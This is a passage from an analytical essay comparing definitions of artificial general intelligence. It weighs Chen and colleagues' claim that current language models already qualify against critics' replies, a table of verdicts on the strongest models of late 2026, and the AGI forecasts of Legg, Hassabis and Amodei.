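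These results support the idea that different tasks share demands that people can understand, because otherwise the ratings would not transfer to new tasks. The results are weaker evidence for 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict success about as well as the full set. They also expect volume, atypicality and ease of guessing to account for an important part of the predictions, and none of these is a cognitive ability. This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as saving computing power by choosing a smaller set of test questions, which *Scales++* (2025) does with similar ratings.

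### Whether a missing ability limits real performance

Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. To test this convincingly, researchers would first rate a set of real jobs for the abilities they demand. They would then use a system's ability profile to predict which jobs it will fail, let it try them all, and repair only the weak ability. If the system then succeeded at the jobs that demand that ability and did no better at the rest, the weakness would explain the failures.

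Zhou and colleagues cover the prediction step, but only for text questions, most of them factual. Their battery doesn't test navigation or full social interaction. They also found that reasoning models did better than other models at logic, at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds. This comparison comes closer to a repair, but developers change many things when they build a reasoning model, and only about 300 of the questions dealt with other minds.

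ARC-AGI-3 provides a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra did much better when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between moves, so losing that reasoning had probably held it back. But Claude Fable 5.2 later beat Astra's score in the plain setup without that help. A weakness in memory can therefore lower a score without setting a fixed limit, because a model can partly make up for it by taking better notes or quickly working things out again.

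Researchers could run the same experiment with paid work. They could rate how much memory each freelance project in the Remote Labor Index demands, then give the projects to a model with and without lasting memory. If memory helped only with the projects that demand it, that would support the cognitive account. If the model without lasting memory did just as well by taking notes, both versions would get the same credit under a goal-based definition, but the note-taking version would still score zero for memory storage on the 2025 battery of Hendrycks and colleagues.

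## Why the same systems get different verdicts

A model that takes notes to make up for missing memory can pass one definition of AGI and fail another. Some researchers think that AGI has arrived despite such gaps. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three other professors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They conclude that large language models meet this definition.

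### The case that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues look for breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each area). They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. Instead they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it even though it calculates better than people do.

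They compare machines with individual people. Nobody knows everything or can do every job, so they don't require that of a machine. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
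- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the first two levels. They add that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

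Weaker evidence is enough to credit a person with general intelligence because human abilities usually come together. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember a new colleague's name two days later. A model's medal is much weaker evidence of a good memory, so a machine needs direct evidence of abilities that are usually taken for granted in people.

They answer many objections by pointing to someone intelligent who has the same limitation. A model has no body, but neither would an alien who talked to people by radio. A model waits for instructions, but so would an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked. People also have false memories and state them confidently. Models learn slowly, but a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year.

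The chess example shows that learning speed is not part of skill at chess. But if both masters took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to be ahead after a year. Chollet's definition is about this difference, so the example convinces only someone who has already rejected that definition.

Philosophers raised other problems in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do but call requiring a body an "anthropocentric bias", even though some human tasks involve movement. They could reply that movement isn't cognitive, but they would then have to say which tasks are. Will Conner objected that the alien example shows only that something without a body can be intelligent, not that it can be *generally* intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, finds a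 similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

Tim Maudlin revived the objection that a big enough lookup table could give the same answers. He argued that trusting a person's answers more than a machine's is not bias. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but needs to look more closely after learning that many people make convincing fakes. The analogy is a good reason to ask for more evidence from machines, but it does not show that Maudlin is right to believe that no amount of behaviour would be enough.

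### The replies

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers built the models and know that they optimise the prediction of tokens (words or parts of words). In his view, this mechanism explains what the models do, so there is no need to suppose they are intelligent. To establish AGI, one would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

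Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any software could meet this condition, because a computer's program and inputs always account for its output, however intelligent that output looks. We can also know that training rewards good predictions without knowing what procedures the network has learned to make them.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, posted by Marcus, is a longer version of another *Nature* reply, which he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers can train models for the benchmarks, and that a model can reach the same answer as a person by a different process. In one experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold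 judgement, while the models gave confident ratings. This difference also matters under a definition based on results, because misplaced confidence leads to mistakes in other cases.

They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI, which they say originally required flexible competence across many environments. They treat economic definitions as another recent departure from that meaning. Legg and Hutter's definition supports their account, but when Gubrud first used the phrase in 1997, he was already writing about replacing human intelligence in industrial and military operations.

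Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that AI's solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined known techniques. AI has since solved much harder problems. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is weak evidence because companies can be slow to adopt a capable system. Their stronger objection is that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set and check their tasks, though Chen and colleagues would say that intelligence doesn't require independence.

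No result would convince some critics that a system is AGI. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an October 2026 essay, argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics cannot adequately model. It also cites critical audits of how benchmarks measure ability. Such audits can discredit a test score but not a new mathematical proof that a computer has checked.

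### One claim under five kinds of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, June 2026) applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed the claim to represent a common argument from 2023 to 2025 and doesn't attribute the wording to anyone.

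The study sorts definitions into five families and rates an example of each as low, partial or high on five criteria. Two of the criteria are whether the definition requires breadth and whether it says exactly what the system has to match:

| Family | Requires breadth | Exact standard of comparison | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Low | Low | Can be AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
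| Economic | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers broadly |
| Levels of AGI | High | Partial | "Emerging", below Competent AGI |
| Human mental tests | High | High | Not AGI |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | High | High | Not AGI |

A sixth position, that intelligence depends too much on people's values to have one shared definition, refuses to give a verdict.

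The performance and mental-test families can both use a "well-educated adult" as their standard and still disagree. Under a performance definition, a system can qualify by beating that adult on a selection of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require it to match the adult in all ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. A claim that a system is AGI under the performance definition sounds stronger than it is, because the definition uses the same adult as the stricter test but requires success only on selected tasks.

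Aguilera Briones calls the study a plausibility argument, not a validation. One person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores. Grouping the definitions a second way led to the same conclusion, but the same person designed that grouping.

The comparison also puts the performance family at a disadvantage, because it scores a reconstructed definition for that family but published definitions, such as OpenAI's charter, for the other four. A vague reconstruction will score badly on exactness. Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires almost all cognitive tasks instead of many, would probably score better on breadth.

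The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before AI did well on the later ARC-AGI tests, and some of the verdicts rest on even older judgements. Morris and colleagues rated chatbots "Emerging" in 2023. *What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026) repeated that rating but made clear that it applied as of 2023.

### The strongest models of late 2026

AI's mathematical results are now far beyond what most experts could do. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an added outside force, can break down in finite time. They also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. (The second proof is only indirect evidence about *public* models. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted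 Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that it came from a system running a non-public Anthropic model.)

Agents can also do long technical projects. Genewein and colleagues mention one that translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. Public models have reached METR's 27-hour time horizon, but the best one completes only 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

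There is much less evidence about lasting memory and learning. According to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*, Demis Hassabis named three gaps in current systems in February 2026: they do not keep learning after training, they cannot plan coherently over years, and they are inconsistent, solving very hard problems but failing at easier ones. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as wanting systems to "continually learn online from experience".

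Later models adapt well within a session, as their scores on unfamiliar games show. They also work on long tasks, but a model can do that with notes and a large context and still start the next task having learned nothing from the last. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), which judges intelligence by how a system works over time, accepts that agents use memory across many steps but says they "so far only display" this feature. The 48-hour memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues would give better evidence than this interpretation, but scores for newer models are missing.

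The table applies the main definitions to the best public models. "Published" marks a verdict that researchers or company leaders have stated, and "inference" marks one drawn here from the evidence.

| Definition | What it asks | What the evidence shows | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks, with individual people as the standard | Expert level in several fields by early 2026, and stronger models since | Met (published) | A list of the tasks |
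| Genewein and colleagues | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" | Not met (published) | A list of the tasks that models still fail |
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" | Median level of *skilled* adults on most cognitive tasks | Models match skilled people at much coding but fail most freelance projects | Arguable (inference), but Genewein and colleagues say no (published) | An agreed set of tasks |
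| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | At best 41.3% of freelance projects | Not met (inference) | Reliable results across most paid work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten mental abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for memory storage | Not met by GPT-5 (published), probably not met now (inference) | Scores for current models, especially for memory |
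| Burnell and colleagues | A rank among people in each of ten faculties | No full profile of a real system | None possible (inference) | A profile, and a threshold for AGI |
| ARC Prize, following Chollet | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning preserved, 81.2% at best in the plain setup | Not shown by this test (published) | Skills beyond the games, and a measure of prior knowledge |
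| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Success in a small sample of environments | No yes-or-no answer (inference) | An agreed reference machine and a threshold |
| Wang | Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Good adaptation within a session | Partly met (inference) | Lasting learning from experience |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' "superhuman adaptable intelligence" | Adapting to exceed humans at any human task, and to useful tasks beyond them | Better than humans at some tasks, worse at much paid work | Not met (inference) | Fast adaptation to the remaining tasks, including physical ones |
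| Vannacci | Behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot explain | Token prediction is explanation enough, in his view | Not met (published) | A way for any software to qualify |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Gaps in continual learning, long-term planning and consistency | Not met (published) | Progress on those gaps, and a discovery like Einstein's |

The papers in the first two rows use nearly the same definition but reach opposite verdicts. Chen and colleagues say yes even though their definition is stricter, requiring almost all cognitive tasks where Genewein and colleagues require most. Better models can't explain the difference either, because Chen and colleagues wrote in February, and Genewein and colleagues still said no in a version that cites results from the autumn.

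The two groups disagree about what a model's successes show. Chen and colleagues treat success in conversation, examinations and expert problems, taken together, as evidence of general ability, as it would be in a person. Genewein and colleagues do not assume that this success carries over to other tasks, but they don't say which tasks the models still fail. A shared list of ordinary cognitive tasks would be more useful here than another definition.

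The third row depends on who counts as the median person. Genewein and colleagues say their AGI is the same as Competent AGI, but Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. The median of all adults is usually easier to reach. If the models fall short of even that median on most tasks, they cannot be Competent AGI.

### What Legg and Hassabis are predicting

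In the interview that The Decoder reported, Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", his typical-human level, by 2028. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) that his provisional estimate had risen to 65%. Legg also wants the tests to be followed by a months-long search for weaknesses, with full access to the system's workings. That search alone could delay confirmation into 2028, even if minimal AGI arrives before then.

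Hassabis has a higher standard, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that in October Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

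Hardly any human could pass the Einstein Test. Legg's minimal AGI has to match a typical person, whereas Hassabis's AGI has to match the best any human mind has done. Chen and colleagues place revolutionary discoveries at their superhuman level and don't require them for AGI. All three could therefore agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### How much definitions explain the dates

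Legg expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after minimal AGI, and the medians of the two Metaculus questions about general AI are about three years apart.

Definitions do not explain all the differences between these forecasts, though. Hassabis's AGI closely resembles Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the start of 2028, Legg's interval would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, two to six years later than Hassabis expects his version. Legg gave that interval in the earlier interview and may have shortened it since. Kanchwala also mentions Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose forecast has a third target. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, which means by early 2028.

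The gap between definitions is much larger in the expert survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites. Its median dates for machines that outperform humans at every task and for the full automation of labour are 69 years apart. The gap had been 104 years in a survey only a year earlier, but the first date then moved 13 years closer and the second moved 48 years closer. A change that large suggests that many respondents had no firm view of how the milestones were related.

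The same report finds that people still disagree substantially when they use the same definition and the same information. Even colleagues with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timing. Forecasts of concrete results show a similar spread. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd scored these groups on what AI systems went on to do, so their differences came mostly from how fast they expected AI to improve, not from what they meant by AGI.
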